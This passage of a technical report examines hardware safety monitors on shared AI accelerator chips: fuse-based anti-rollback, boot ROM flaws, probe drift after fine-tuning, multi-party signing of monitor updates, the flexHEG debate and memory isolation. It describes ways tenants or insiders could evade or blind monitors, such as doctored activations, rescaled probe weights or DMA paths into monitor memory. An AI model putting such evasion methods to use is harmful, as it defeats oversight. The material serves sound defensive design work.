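| 256-bit key hash | 256 ÷ 8 | 32 bytes |
| Caliptra's key hash | 384 ÷ 8 | 48 bytes |
| 64 version fuses | 64 ÷ 8 | 8 bytes |
| The same fuses in triplicate | 3 × 64 ÷ 8 | 24 bytes |
| Fuse fields in Caliptra's ROM specification | 2,603 ÷ 8 | about 325 bytes |
| Linear probe for one layer | 8,192 × 1 byte | 8 KB |
| Linear probes for 80 layers | 80 × 8 KB | 640 KB |

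Designers choose the capacity of OTP memory for each chip, so there is no standard size. For example, the fuse fields in Caliptra's ROM specification, which include secret values and certificate data, total about 325 bytes. A probe for a single layer is about 25 times that size. The whole chip will need more fuses for other purposes, but the comparison suggests that OTP memory should hold the means to check the monitor rather than the monitor itself.

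Mask ROM has more room. Microchip's *Boot ROM* describes a chip that stores its secure-boot firmware in a 64 KB ROM and its keys in fuses. A ROM of that size could hold probes for eight layers if it held nothing else.

Permanence would still be a problem with a larger ROM, because each set of probe weights works only for the model it was trained on. A tenant who brought a new model would need new weights, and the manufacturer would have to make new chips to supply them. Fixed storage is more plausible for a monitor that doesn't depend on the model, such as El-Hadedy's gate, whose rule for approving jobs can stay the same when the model changes.

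### Why 64 fuses allow 64 steps

If the vendor fixes a flaw in version 5 of the monitor by releasing version 6, version 5 still has a valid signature, so an insider could reinstall it to exploit the flaw. An anti-rollback mechanism prevents this by recording the lowest version the chip will accept. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* assumes an attacker who controls how firmware reaches the chip, for instance through the flash memory or a server that supplies it over the network.

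OTP memory cannot store this minimum as an ordinary binary number. To go from 3, which is 011 in binary, to 4, which is 100, the chip would have to turn two ones back into zeros. Instead, the minimum is the number of burned bits:

| Minimum version | State of the 64 fuses |
|---|---|
| 0 | All 64 intact |
| 1 | 1 burned, 63 intact |
| 2 | 2 burned, 62 intact |
| 64 | All 64 burned |

Each increase permanently burns one more fuse, so 64 fuses allow 64 increases. A binary counter would need only 7 bits for the same range, but the extra 57 bits ensure that the counter can only go up.

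If the vendor raised the minimum version every month, the fuses would last five years and four months. After that, the chip would still reject everything below version 64. It could run version 65, but the vendor could no longer make it reject version 64 if someone found a flaw in that version.

In practice the fuses can last longer, because the vendor doesn't have to raise the minimum with every release. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a device runs version 10 while the minimum stays at 7. The operator can go back to versions 7 to 9 if version 10 causes trouble, but an attacker can go back to them too. Caliptra's own firmware has 128 version bits. For the other components on a chip, the specification recommends storing each bit three times and treating it as burned if any copy is, because fuses are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to change to 1 by themselves.

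Only code in ROM may burn the version fuses, and it may do so only before any changeable firmware runs and only when an authenticated firmware image specifies it. If changeable firmware could burn them, an attacker who took it over might raise the minimum version above every existing release and stop the chip from starting. The vendor could do the same by mistake, and the only remedy would be a new release that meets the new minimum.

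The specification leaves two openings that matter for a monitor. One is a single fuse, meant only for development and manufacturing, that turns off anti-rollback entirely. Burning it is permanent, so CHIPS Alliance says that nobody should ever set it on a production device and that the ROM code should check for this.

On a chip with Caliptra, the monitor would probably be one of up to 127 components described in a signed list called the manifest. The manifest as a whole has a minimum version. Each component can also have its own minimum version, but this is optional, and signed firmware, not ROM code, enforces it when loading the component. If the chip's designers forget to assign fuses to the monitor, the firmware skips the check of the monitor's minimum version and only logs a warning.

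### A flaw that lasts as long as the chip

The main drawback of mask ROM is that nobody can fix a flaw in it. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), a security advisory published in April, describes a flaw in the boot ROM of seven series of Qualcomm chips. An attacker with physical access can use the flaw to bypass secure boot and run any code with the highest privileges, although the advisory rates the attack as highly complex. The chips are used in phones, modems and cars, not AI servers.

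According to Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026), the error is in a recovery feature that lets repair shops load a signed program onto a dead device over a cable. This feature is part of the boot ROM, so it accepts outside data before any other protection has started. Qualcomm confirmed the flaw and promised to leave it out of future chips, but it can't fix the ones already made. Kaspersky says other chips based on Qualcomm's technology may also be affected. Kaspersky could not confirm that malicious code would survive losing all power, so cutting the power may remove it, but an attacker could then attack again.

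A similar flaw in an AI accelerator could let an owner or a technician start the chip with an altered monitor, or without one. The signature check, version check and write lock would probably all fail together, because the same ROM code carries them out. The operator could only guard the machines more closely or replace the chips. Tenants could not exploit a flaw that required physical access, but a flaw in a data-centre chip might not require it. Caliptra's ROM code takes its firmware from a mailbox that other parts of the chip can write to, so an attacker might be able to use software alone to exploit an error in how the ROM handles that input.

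Defenders of fixed code reply that designers should keep it very small and verify it thoroughly. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra's scope "deliberately minimalistic". Bryankel reports that the project publishes its tests and results, and that independent firms formally verify the circuits, which means proving mathematically that they have certain stated properties. Caliptra's ROM code is also written largely in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the errors that let attackers write to memory they shouldn't.

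This makes Caliptra far easier to examine than the systems Anderson rejected, but it is not tiny. Bryankel puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. Before it loads any firmware, the ROM code responds to 17 kinds of command, including requests for certificates, random numbers and signature checks. The code for each command is permanent and accepts outside input before the firmware has started, as Qualcomm's recovery feature did. The formal proofs cover only the properties that someone specified. CHIPS Alliance describes work by Google, Microsoft and others to test more of the hardware blocks for version 2.2. It is therefore hard to claim that Caliptra as a whole meets Anderson's standard of complete analysis, though the few functions that a monitor needs most may be able to meet it.

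OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust project, allows corrections to the ROM code. Its *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes reserving part of the OTP memory for them. The chip must authenticate each correction before storing it, and the ROM code should be able to block further corrections before it hands over control. The project allows corrections because ROM code that is new for each chip is more likely to contain errors, and because the most advanced manufacturing processes may not support flash memory on the same chip, where designers would otherwise put code they might need to fix.

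Patching lets whoever can sign a correction change code that was supposed to be fixed, at least until the space for corrections runs out. The part of the ROM code that checks corrections must also work from the start, because an attacker who can defeat it could install their own corrections.

In a sensible design for a safety monitor, mask ROM would hold only the code that checks signatures and versions, sets the write locks and releases the tenants' cores. The monitor's program and weights would be signed firmware, so the vendor could repair them and adapt them to new models. However, anyone holding the signing key could also weaken the monitor, and the ROM code would accept the weaker version as genuine.

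## Who may update the monitor, and whom it serves

The signing key's power over the monitor is hard to avoid. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A monitor that anyone can change is useless, because a tenant or an insider can disable it.
2. A monitor fitted to one model may fail on the next.
3. So someone must be able to change it.
4. Whoever can change the monitor controls it.

Fixing bugs is one reason to update a monitor, but the more serious reason is the claim that new models require updates. If bugs were the only reason, designers could put a small, thoroughly tested monitor in ROM and do without the key. The claim is false for El-Hadedy's gate, which never reads the model's internals. It is obviously true for a linear probe with 8,192 weights if the next model's layer has only 4,096 activations. The claim needs testing for the case in between, where a tenant makes routine changes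 to a model that the monitor already fits.

### Probes after a model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained linear probes to recognise four things in a prompt: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models in up to 12 ways and tested the probes again. With probes at six depths in each model, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

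Five of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, or further training on new data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantized model.

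Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
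| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the changes, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC, against 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests among lookalikes. The harmful-request probes had a median AUC loss of only 0.024, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the median share of harmful prompts they caught fell by 10 percentage points.

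The information the probes needed was usually still in the model. New probes that Duan trained on the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An easier repair needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the frozen probe. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired them all by Duan's low standard, which was to recover half the lost AUC or get back above 0.70. Many results were far better. The personal-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to about their original 0.855.

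This repair is an update to the monitor. If the map is linear, with matrix *A*, the repaired probe computes *w* · (*Aa*) from its weights *w* and the new activations *a*. That equals (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *a*, so the repair is a new set of weights of the same size, and someone has to load them. That person also needs activations from both versions of the tenant's model. If the tenant supplies them, it might be able to doctor them so that the repaired probe misses what it was meant to catch.

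Duan did not test that attack, or fine-tuning designed to evade a probe, so the failure rates cover only accidental failures. A tenant trying to evade the probe might do more damage. Whether larger models behave the same way is also unknown.

### The same model on different settings

A probe's inputs can change even when the model's weights do not. GPUs often add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the batch size (the number of requests processed together), and the order affects how the results are rounded. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on the models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri trained 768 probes at a batch size of 4, each in one of three number formats (float32 and the less precise float16 and bfloat16), and then ran them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in other formats.

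For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.08% of individual verdicts differed between two runs. For probes that read the 20th generated token (a word or piece of a word), 2.8% of verdicts differed. Nearly all of those differences came from cases where the two runs had generated different text. In those cases, 12.9% of verdicts differed, compared with 0.15% where the text matched.

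The texts differ because rounding can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and every token after that may differ as well. In bfloat16, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had diverged by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In float32, changing the batch size altered no text and none of 201,960 verdicts.

These probes classified film reviews and spam, not dangerous requests. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they must keep false alarms rare on harder examples. With that reservation, the two studies support a narrower version of the claim about new models. A probe can probably stay fixed when the operator changes the batch size or quantizes the model, but it often needs new weights after fine-tuning, which many tenants rent chips to do. An auditor who reruns a job should also expect some verdicts on generated text to differ even if nobody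 has cheated.

### Four ways to handle updates

Designers can choose among four arrangements. In the table, *n* is the number of parties who can sign an update and *k* is the number of signatures the chip requires.

| Arrangement | If someone steals a key | If a signer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole monitor fixed in ROM | There is no key to steal | There is no signer, and nobody can repair the monitor |
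| Fixed program, signed parameters | The thief can blind the monitor but not replace its program | The monitor keeps running and may go stale |
| One vendor signs everything | The thief can replace the monitor on every chip that accepts the key | Nobody gets repairs |
| *k* of *n* parties must sign | Nothing happens until the thief has *k* keys | Nothing happens until *n* − *k* + 1 parties refuse |

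An operator with a fully fixed probe could accept only the models that the probe fits. But the chip would then need a list of approved models, and someone would still have to hold a key to sign changes to that list.

Fixing the program and updating only the parameters still leaves most of a probe open to change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a parameter within a set range could require fewer signatures than changing the whole system, but a thief with the key could get around such limits. If the program rejects any alarm threshold above 10, the thief could leave the threshold alone and divide all the weights by 1,000, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to 10,000. The program could also check the overall size of the weights, but the thief could then load weights of the right size that respond to something irrelevant.

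A better check would test each new probe on known examples before accepting it. Stored activations would become unreliable for this once the model changed, because a probe correctly repaired for the new model might fail on activations from the old one. The program would have to run the new model on stored prompts and score the results. This is possible but requires much more fixed code than a comparison with a threshold.

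If a single vendor signs all the updates, one stolen key can affect every chip. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in cars, warns that an attacker with a stolen signing key could spread malicious but validly signed firmware across a whole fleet of vehicles. Carmakers typically use a root key only to authorise other keys, which sign the firmware. An AI chip vendor could do the same and cancel a stolen signing key by burning a fuse in each chip. But an insider who controls what reaches the chip might hold back the message that cancels the key. A vendor might also stop signing updates because it has gone out of business, dropped an old product or received a government order.

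### Signatures from several parties

The most detailed plans for shared signing come from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the wider proposal behind the checking processor that Petrie and Aarne describe. It puts that "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and optionally lets it enforce rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, proposed firmware that several parties would have to approve. Because flexHEG is meant for agreements between states, the signers would mostly be governments. For a monitor on a shared cloud chip, they might instead be the operator, the chip vendor and an outside auditor.

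Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in pseudocode. The processor hashes the new firmware and goes through the signatures that came with it. It skips any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted, and checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

A thief therefore needs *k* keys to forge an update, while *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block one by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so any extra protection against theft makes refusal more powerful:

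| Signatures required from five parties | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each of five keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief would get at least three would be about 0.12%. Real thefts may not be independent, since several signers could store their keys in the same product. Because Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the list of signers, a thief with enough keys could permanently remove the honest signers.

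An owner who dislikes a stricter monitor can choose not to install it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chip should need a new licence periodically, and that each licence should specify the oldest firmware version it allows. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten that delay but are more work for operators. They also make each refusal more urgent, since a chip without a licence stops working.

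*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring every approver to sign a change to the rules, but letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. One government could then veto a new rule without shutting down everyone's chips.

If an extension needs only a few signatures, a government could publicly agree to a stricter rule, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and keep using the old firmware in some of its data centres. Those chips could not detect that the stricter version existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but again lets approvers threaten to refuse. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could together refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Another option in the proposal is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs,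 so that nobody could secretly sign two conflicting versions, but the proposal leaves the details to further research.

It also describes a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips. That state could then refuse to sign anything and disable everyone else's chips.

Some people might want every major power to have such a veto because advanced AI affects them all. A cloud operator with paying tenants would find it much harder to accept a veto that stops the chips. A sensible arrangement for the operator might let old firmware keep running but block newly fine-tuned models until the signers had approved a monitor for them.

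### The case for monitors that owners cannot remove

So far the monitor's main adversaries have been thieves and tenants. A cloud operator already decides which jobs to run, so a monitor that tenants can't remove adds little to its power to stop them, though it may let the operator watch them more closely. Control of the monitor is more contentious when it serves a regulator or another state, because the monitor must then resist tampering by the chip's owner.

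*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from rivalry between states. A government is reluctant to restrict its own AI companies unless it can be sure its rivals are doing the same, and there is no inspector that all the major powers would trust. A processor that the owner cannot remove could take the inspector's place. For example, it could confirm, without revealing how a developer trained a model, that the training stayed below a compute limit.

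The 2024 memo adds that punishing violations afterwards may be useless if a violation causes a catastrophe. It therefore demands that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. *International Security Applications* similarly argues that a smuggled chip that enforces its own rules would still enforce them in a secret data centre.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a version of the argument aimed at businesses as well as governments. It compares AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled and were reluctant to buy. Similarly, AI developers can't prove how they trained a model or which safeguards they built in without giving someone full access to it. IFP argues that this forces governments to choose between no oversight and intrusive oversight. It proposes a three-year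 research programme costing about $30 million, with open designs that outsiders can inspect. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the essay restates their case rather than independently confirming it.

Supporters also argue that governments that come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons will impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEG would intrude less than the alternatives. They may be right about governments that have already decided to act. But a cheap and precise tool could tempt governments that would otherwise leave AI alone. Petrie and colleagues themselves say that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the chips at very little cost.

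### The case against

The best-known objection comes from NVIDIA. In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a response (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that NVIDIA's GPUs contain any of the three and argues that they never should.

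NVIDIA's main argument against a kill switch is that any built-in control is a single point of failure, since an attacker who gains access can use it against everyone. Its example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a customer's car. It accepts functions such as remote wiping on phones, because the user chooses and controls them.

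NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. NVIDIA's statement is largely about secret backdoors and shutdowns without the user's knowledge, so part of it doesn't apply to flexHEG, whose designers want an open design and public rules. Requiring several signatures also removes the reliance on a single key. But if every chip runs the same guarantee firmware, there is still a risk of a single point of failure. A flaw in that firmware could let an attacker disable every chip without stealing any key, and the owners could not remove it.

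NVIDIA's position is also closer to the flexHEG proposals than it sounds. Its recent GPUs already check their firmware at start-up, so an owner cannot freely replace it. FlexHEG would also let the firmware refuse the owner's jobs, and would set a deadline for installing new versions.

Surveillance is a separate worry because a processor that can check how someone trained a model has to see much of the training, and a later update could make it report more. *International Security Applications* replies that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. That is less reassuring if a government can punish users for refusing or withhold the chip's licence.

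The controls could also block legitimate research. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws. The computation is the same whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the chip cannot distinguish the two uses. Similarly, a rule against training on dangerous biological data might stop a vaccine laboratory as well as a terrorist. An outdated probe would add false alarms.

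One proposed safeguard is a minimum set of computations that the chip always allows, such as any job on a small enough cluster. This would protect much academic research. But nobody could force owners to accept a correction, so any loophole in the set could last as long as the chip.

### Protecting owners from later firmware

David Dalrymple (davidad), who first proposed flexHEG, has tried to address the fear of surveillance in the design itself. In *flexHEG*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Dalrymple (2025) distinguishes three properties of a secure computer. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, integrity means that nobody else can alter it, and availability means that nobody else can stop the owner's computation. Dalrymple requires that the device never help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality or integrity, whatever firmware it later receives. The authority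 can control only availability, and it must disclose the policies under which it blocks computation.

The device must also support a link that physically carries data in but not out. New rules could arrive over this link, perhaps every ten minutes, but even malicious firmware could not use it to send out the owner's secrets.

This would be a strong answer to covert surveillance if engineers could build it. It would not answer NVIDIA's complaint about the parking brake, because an authority that controls availability can still shut the hardware down. Dalrymple requires only that the authority announce when it will do so.

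A one-way link also rules out monitors that report to someone. Designers could compromise by letting the monitor send out one bit per job to indicate whether it raised an alarm. If the chip ran 1,000 jobs a second, malicious firmware could use those bits to leak data at 1,000 bits a second. Leaking a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take almost 18 years, but leaking a password would take less than a second.

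An authority that can stop the chip can also undermine confidentiality. It could set a policy that the chip runs only if the owner hands over certain records. The device would not have leaked anything, but the owner would have little choice. For this reason, Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, conclude that this is most likely infeasible in early versions. The chip would need a precise language for describing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that enforces the limits and that nobody can update. Dalrymple is optimistic about writing software without exploitable bugs, and cites HACMS, a US military research project from 2013 to 2017. But a proof that code meets its specification does not show that the specification covers every kind of backdoor,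 and a mistake in the permanent layer would be as hard to fix as one in boot ROM.

Petrie and colleagues think the closest practical substitute is a device that only verifies claims and never forces its owner to update. That would meet much of NVIDIA's objection, but it would give up most of the power to stop an owner who no longer wants to cooperate. A cloud operator could still use such a device to enforce updates on tenants, by refusing to rent chips to anyone who won't run the current monitor.

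## Separate cores and memory for the monitor

A correctly signed monitor may run beside tenants' programs for weeks after the chip starts. Throughout that time, the hardware must stop those programs from overwriting the monitor, changing its settings or taking over its processor. Chip designers can do this in three ways, which differ in how much of the chip must work correctly for the separation to hold.

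### Three strengths of separation

The weakest arrangement uses *privilege levels* on a single core. The monitor and the tenant's program take turns on the core, which forbids certain instructions and memory areas while it runs the tenant's program. In Keystone, for example, an open framework for trusted execution environments on processors with the RISC-V instruction set, a small controlling program runs in the core's most privileged mode. The operating system and applications run in two lower modes. Whenever the core switches programs, the controlling program rewrites a short list of memory ranges that the core may use. *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020) extended Keystone to cover accelerators and other devices, and measured about 4,950 clock cycles for each switch.

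When the monitor shares a core with the tenant, the defender has to trust the whole core, all the code that runs in its most privileged mode, and the switch between programs. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi et al., 2022) lists successful attacks on several commercial products that depend on a shared core in this way. A timer also has to interrupt the tenant regularly so that the monitor can run.

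With *filtered cores*, the monitor runs on its own cores, and circuits called access filters check memory requests. Software can change the filters' rules, for instance when one tenant replaces another. The Guillotine proposal for containing dangerous AI models would also run the supervising software on separate cores. The monitor no longer waits for a turn to run, but every path to its memory needs a filter, and the defender has to trust the filters, the code that sets their rules, and the labels that identify who sent each request.

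*Hard-wired separation* is the strongest form. The monitor has its own cores and memory, and no wires lead from the tenants' cores to that memory, so there are no access rules to misconfigure. The defender has to trust only that the manufacturer built the wiring as designed and that any channel the designers left open on purpose is safe. However, nobody can change the division after manufacture.

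| Separation | What must work correctly | Where an attacker would look |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege levels on one core | The core, its most privileged code and the switch between programs | A bug in any of them |
| Separate cores behind filters | The filters, the labels on requests and the code that sets the rules | A path without a filter, or a way to change a rule |
| Separate cores with no path to the monitor's memory | The wiring and any channel left open | A bug in how the monitor handles incoming data |

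The monitor's own program must always be sound. Yao and colleagues call a component "strongly trusted" if it must withstand hostile input, and "weakly trusted" if it only has to work when nobody is attacking it. A banking program with a core to itself needs only weak trust in that core, because no hostile program can use it at the same time. A safety monitor benefits less from having its own core, because it must read data that a possibly hostile tenant has chosen.

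### How an access filter checks a request

Suppose the example chip has 64 GB of external memory. Tenant A has the first 32 GB, tenant B the next 28 GB and the monitor the last 4 GB. If one of B's cores tries to write at the 61 GB mark, inside the monitor's memory, the hardware handles the attempt like this:

1. *Request.* The core sends a write request with a start address and a length.
2. *Label.* The hardware attaches a label that identifies the core's owner. B's program cannot choose or change this label.
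3. *Lookup.* The filter finds B's rule, which allows reading and writing between 32 and 60 GB.
4. *Range check.* The filter checks whether the whole request lies within that range.
5. *Permission check.* It checks whether the rule allows this kind of operation.
6. *Decision.* If both checks succeed, the request goes on to memory. Otherwise the memory stays unchanged and the core receives an error.

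The range check fails when a tenant requests the monitor's memory. The filter could also notify the monitor, since a tenant that makes such a request is either faulty or hostile.

If a rule covers the addresses from *s* up to *e*, and a request for *n* bytes starts at address *a*, the range check is:

*s* ≤ *a* and *a* + *n* ≤ *e*

The filter must check where an access ends as well as where it starts. Suppose B asks to write 64 KB, starting 4 KB below the 60 GB mark. The start address is inside B's range, so a filter that checked only the start would let B overwrite the first 60 KB of the monitor's memory. The end check can also fail if *a* + *n* is too large for the circuit to represent, because the sum wraps round to a small number and passes. A safer circuit first confirms that *a* is no greater than *e*, then that *n* is no greater than *e* − *a*.

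These are the rules that the example chip would need:

| Requester | A's memory | B's memory | Monitor's memory | Filter settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cores | Read, write | None | None | None |
| B's cores | None | Read, write | None | None |
| Monitor's cores | Read | Read | Read, write | None |
| Management processor | Write, to clear it | Write, to clear it | None after start-up | Write, except locked rules |

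The third row provides the one-way barrier that a monitor needs and that products that separate customers usually lack. The barrier requires separate permissions for reading and writing, but no special circuit. It also creates a new risk, because A could read B's data if A took control of the monitor through a bug. Giving each tenant a separate monitor would avoid this risk but use more cores.

An insider might try to change the table. The boot code's write lock protects the rules for the monitor's memory, so the management processor can change only the tenants' rules as customers come and go. The locked rules must take priority over all others, or the management processor could add a new rule that gives B the last 4 GB.

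### DMA engines and the network-on-chip

If a filter checks only the cores' memory accesses, A can bypass it through the DMA engines. When an engine may write anywhere and the filter checks the engine's rights instead of A's, A can have the engine copy data into the monitor's memory. Security researchers call a component a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into misusing its greater rights. In 2026, researchers at New York University and UC Santa Barbara reported making six of seven accelerators act beyond the rights of the application using them.

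Each copy request therefore has to carry the label of the tenant that queued it, and the filter has to check both the source and the destination. If it checked only the destination, tenant A could copy the monitor's weights and thresholds into its own memory and work out how to stay below the thresholds.

Ordinary computers filter devices' memory requests with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU). This unit translates the addresses a device uses into physical addresses and blocks any that are not in its tables. Looking up addresses in the tables takes time. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues) measured the effect on a small neural-network accelerator of the kind found in phones. An IOMMU that stored only four recent translations slowed some networks by up to 20%, and one that stored 32 still caused a slowdown of nearly 10%.

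The paper's own design relies on neural networks moving data in a few large blocks: inputs, weights and outputs. When a DMA request arrives, one register translates the block's address, and another holds the permitted physical range and operations. If the request passes, the DMA engine splits it into 64-byte packets. An IOMMU would check every packet, so a 64 KB copy would take 1,024 checks, whereas the registers check the whole request once, before it is split. In the tests, the registers needed only about 5% as many translations as the IOMMU, and the slowdown was close to zero.

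The tests used six fairly small networks, including ResNet and BERT. A program that scattered its data over many small areas would need more registers or would have to update them often, and might lose this advantage.

A filter in front of external memory also misses data that cores send one another directly over the network-on-chip. A tenant's core might use this route to write into the fast memory beside the monitor's core. In the design from Feng and colleagues, the sending core's network controller attaches an identity to the start of each transfer. The receiving core's controller compares this identity with its own and rejects the transfer if they differ. Once it accepts a transfer, it closes the channel to other cores until the transfer ends. This check added no measurable delay, while sending the same data through protected external memory took about three times as long.

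The layout of the assigned cores matters too. A program might expect a two-by-two square of cores but receive a row of four, so that its data goes to the wrong cores. Feng and colleagues therefore have a trusted program check the layout before the job starts. An insider might deliberately assign the wrong layout to route a tenant's activations past the monitor.

Two further paths are easy to overlook. The circuit that looks up page tables issues its own memory reads, so Schneider and colleagues gave it a separate checking unit in their test processor. The filters' settings often have memory addresses, so any tenant that could write to those addresses could change the filters' rules.

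sNPU's rules would not suit a safety monitor without changes. Feng and colleagues built it to protect confidential models from other software on a phone, and it divides everything into "secure" and "normal" with a single bit. The example chip has two tenants and a monitor, so it would need at least two bits. The rules for on-chip memory are a bigger problem. If a secure core touches normal data in memory that several cores share, the hardware marks that data as secure, and the normal program loses access to it. A monitor running on a secure core would therefore lock tenants out of the data it inspected. In memory that belongs to one core, a secure program cannot read normal data at all. Designers would have to add a form of reading that leaves the label unchanged.

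### What the prototypes cost

The filters in *Composite Enclaves* are inside the cores. Schneider and colleagues modified an existing design for an accelerator with 4,096 RISC-V cores in clusters of eight, the same cluster size as on the example chip. One core in each cluster can set four rules, and a unit in each of the eight cores enforces them. When the cluster changes tasks, its firmware clears the fast local memory, sets new rules and starts the next task in an unprivileged mode. This firmware has 143 lines of assembly and 73 lines of C, small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor.

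The main drawback of the checks is lower speed. They lengthened the slowest chain of circuits that has to finish within one clock cycle, so the clock fell from 750 to 666 MHz. That is a loss of about 11%, though Schneider and colleagues report 15%. The accelerator's area fell by 0.7%, but only because some other circuits can be smaller at a lower speed.

Four rules are also very few, since a tenant that kept its code, weights, inputs and outputs in separate areas would use all of them. The firmware gets its rules from the host, so a monitor that had to withstand an insider would need rules from another source.

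*Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a shared cloud chip. It considers an AI accelerator whose tenants do not trust one another or the operator. One filter checks traffic between cores and another checks access to external memory. Both use a table that records which cores belong to which job, and only a security program on the accelerator can change it. A monitor could have its own entry in the table, with permission to read the other jobs' memory.

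Their circuits would take up an estimated 0.2% of the accelerator's area and slow inference by about 1%. These figures come from circuit synthesis (using software to turn a design into a list of gates) and simulation, since they did not build the chip.

*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence from a real accelerator. They changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A data-centre chip to keep a malicious host away from customers' models. The chip has 32 cores for neural networks, four general-purpose cores, a task scheduler and a separate control processor. Only the control processor manages the filter on all transfers between the host and the chip.

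The host first copies an encrypted model and encrypted data to the chip's memory and sends a command to start the job. The scheduler then has the control processor remove the host's access to that memory. The scheduler starts decryption only after the control processor confirms the removal, and if the removal fails, the chip stops. When the job is done, the chip encrypts the results before the host regains access.

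With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, GuardAIn slowed a model with 125 million parameters by 0.91% and one with 8 billion by 0.028%. With inputs of 50 tokens, the small model ran 16% slower, because the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of a short job's running time. Loading the small model took 50 to 71% longer. Much of this overhead comes from encryption, which a safety monitor might not need.

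GuardAIn shows that a firmware update can stop a host administrator from accessing an existing chip's memory, if the chip already has a filter and a separate processor to control it. That processor also intercepts all commands from the host, so a monitor that approves jobs could plausibly run on it.

GuardAIn allows only one tenant per chip. The host's software manages the page tables for the chip's memory, and supporting several tenants would require moving that work onto the chip. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues also doubt that sharing is worthwhile, because large language models can fill a chip's memory by themselves. If they are right, operators should worry less about rival tenants and more about a single tenant trying to evade its monitor.

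The Barkhausen Institut, a German research institute, takes the idea of filtering every path furthest. *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma) describes a chip meant to let designers use accelerators from suppliers they have no reason to trust. Each tile of the chip contains a processor or accelerator, its own memory and a communication unit that controls all traffic in and out. By default, no tile can communicate with any other. A small operating system on a separate kernel tile opens each channel, and the communication units enforce its decisions.

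In the paper's example, a voice assistant uses one accelerator to turn speech into text and another to work out what the user wants. The first receives the sound and the second only the text, so neither gets more data than it needs. On a shared AI chip, the kernel tile could give the monitor a channel to each tenant's memory without giving tenants a channel back.

Pauls and colleagues list the components the user still has to trust: the kernel tile, its operating system, the network, the communication units and whichever accelerators the job uses. The list for a safety monitor could omit the tenants' accelerators but not the kernel tile, because anyone who took over that tile could open a channel to the monitor.

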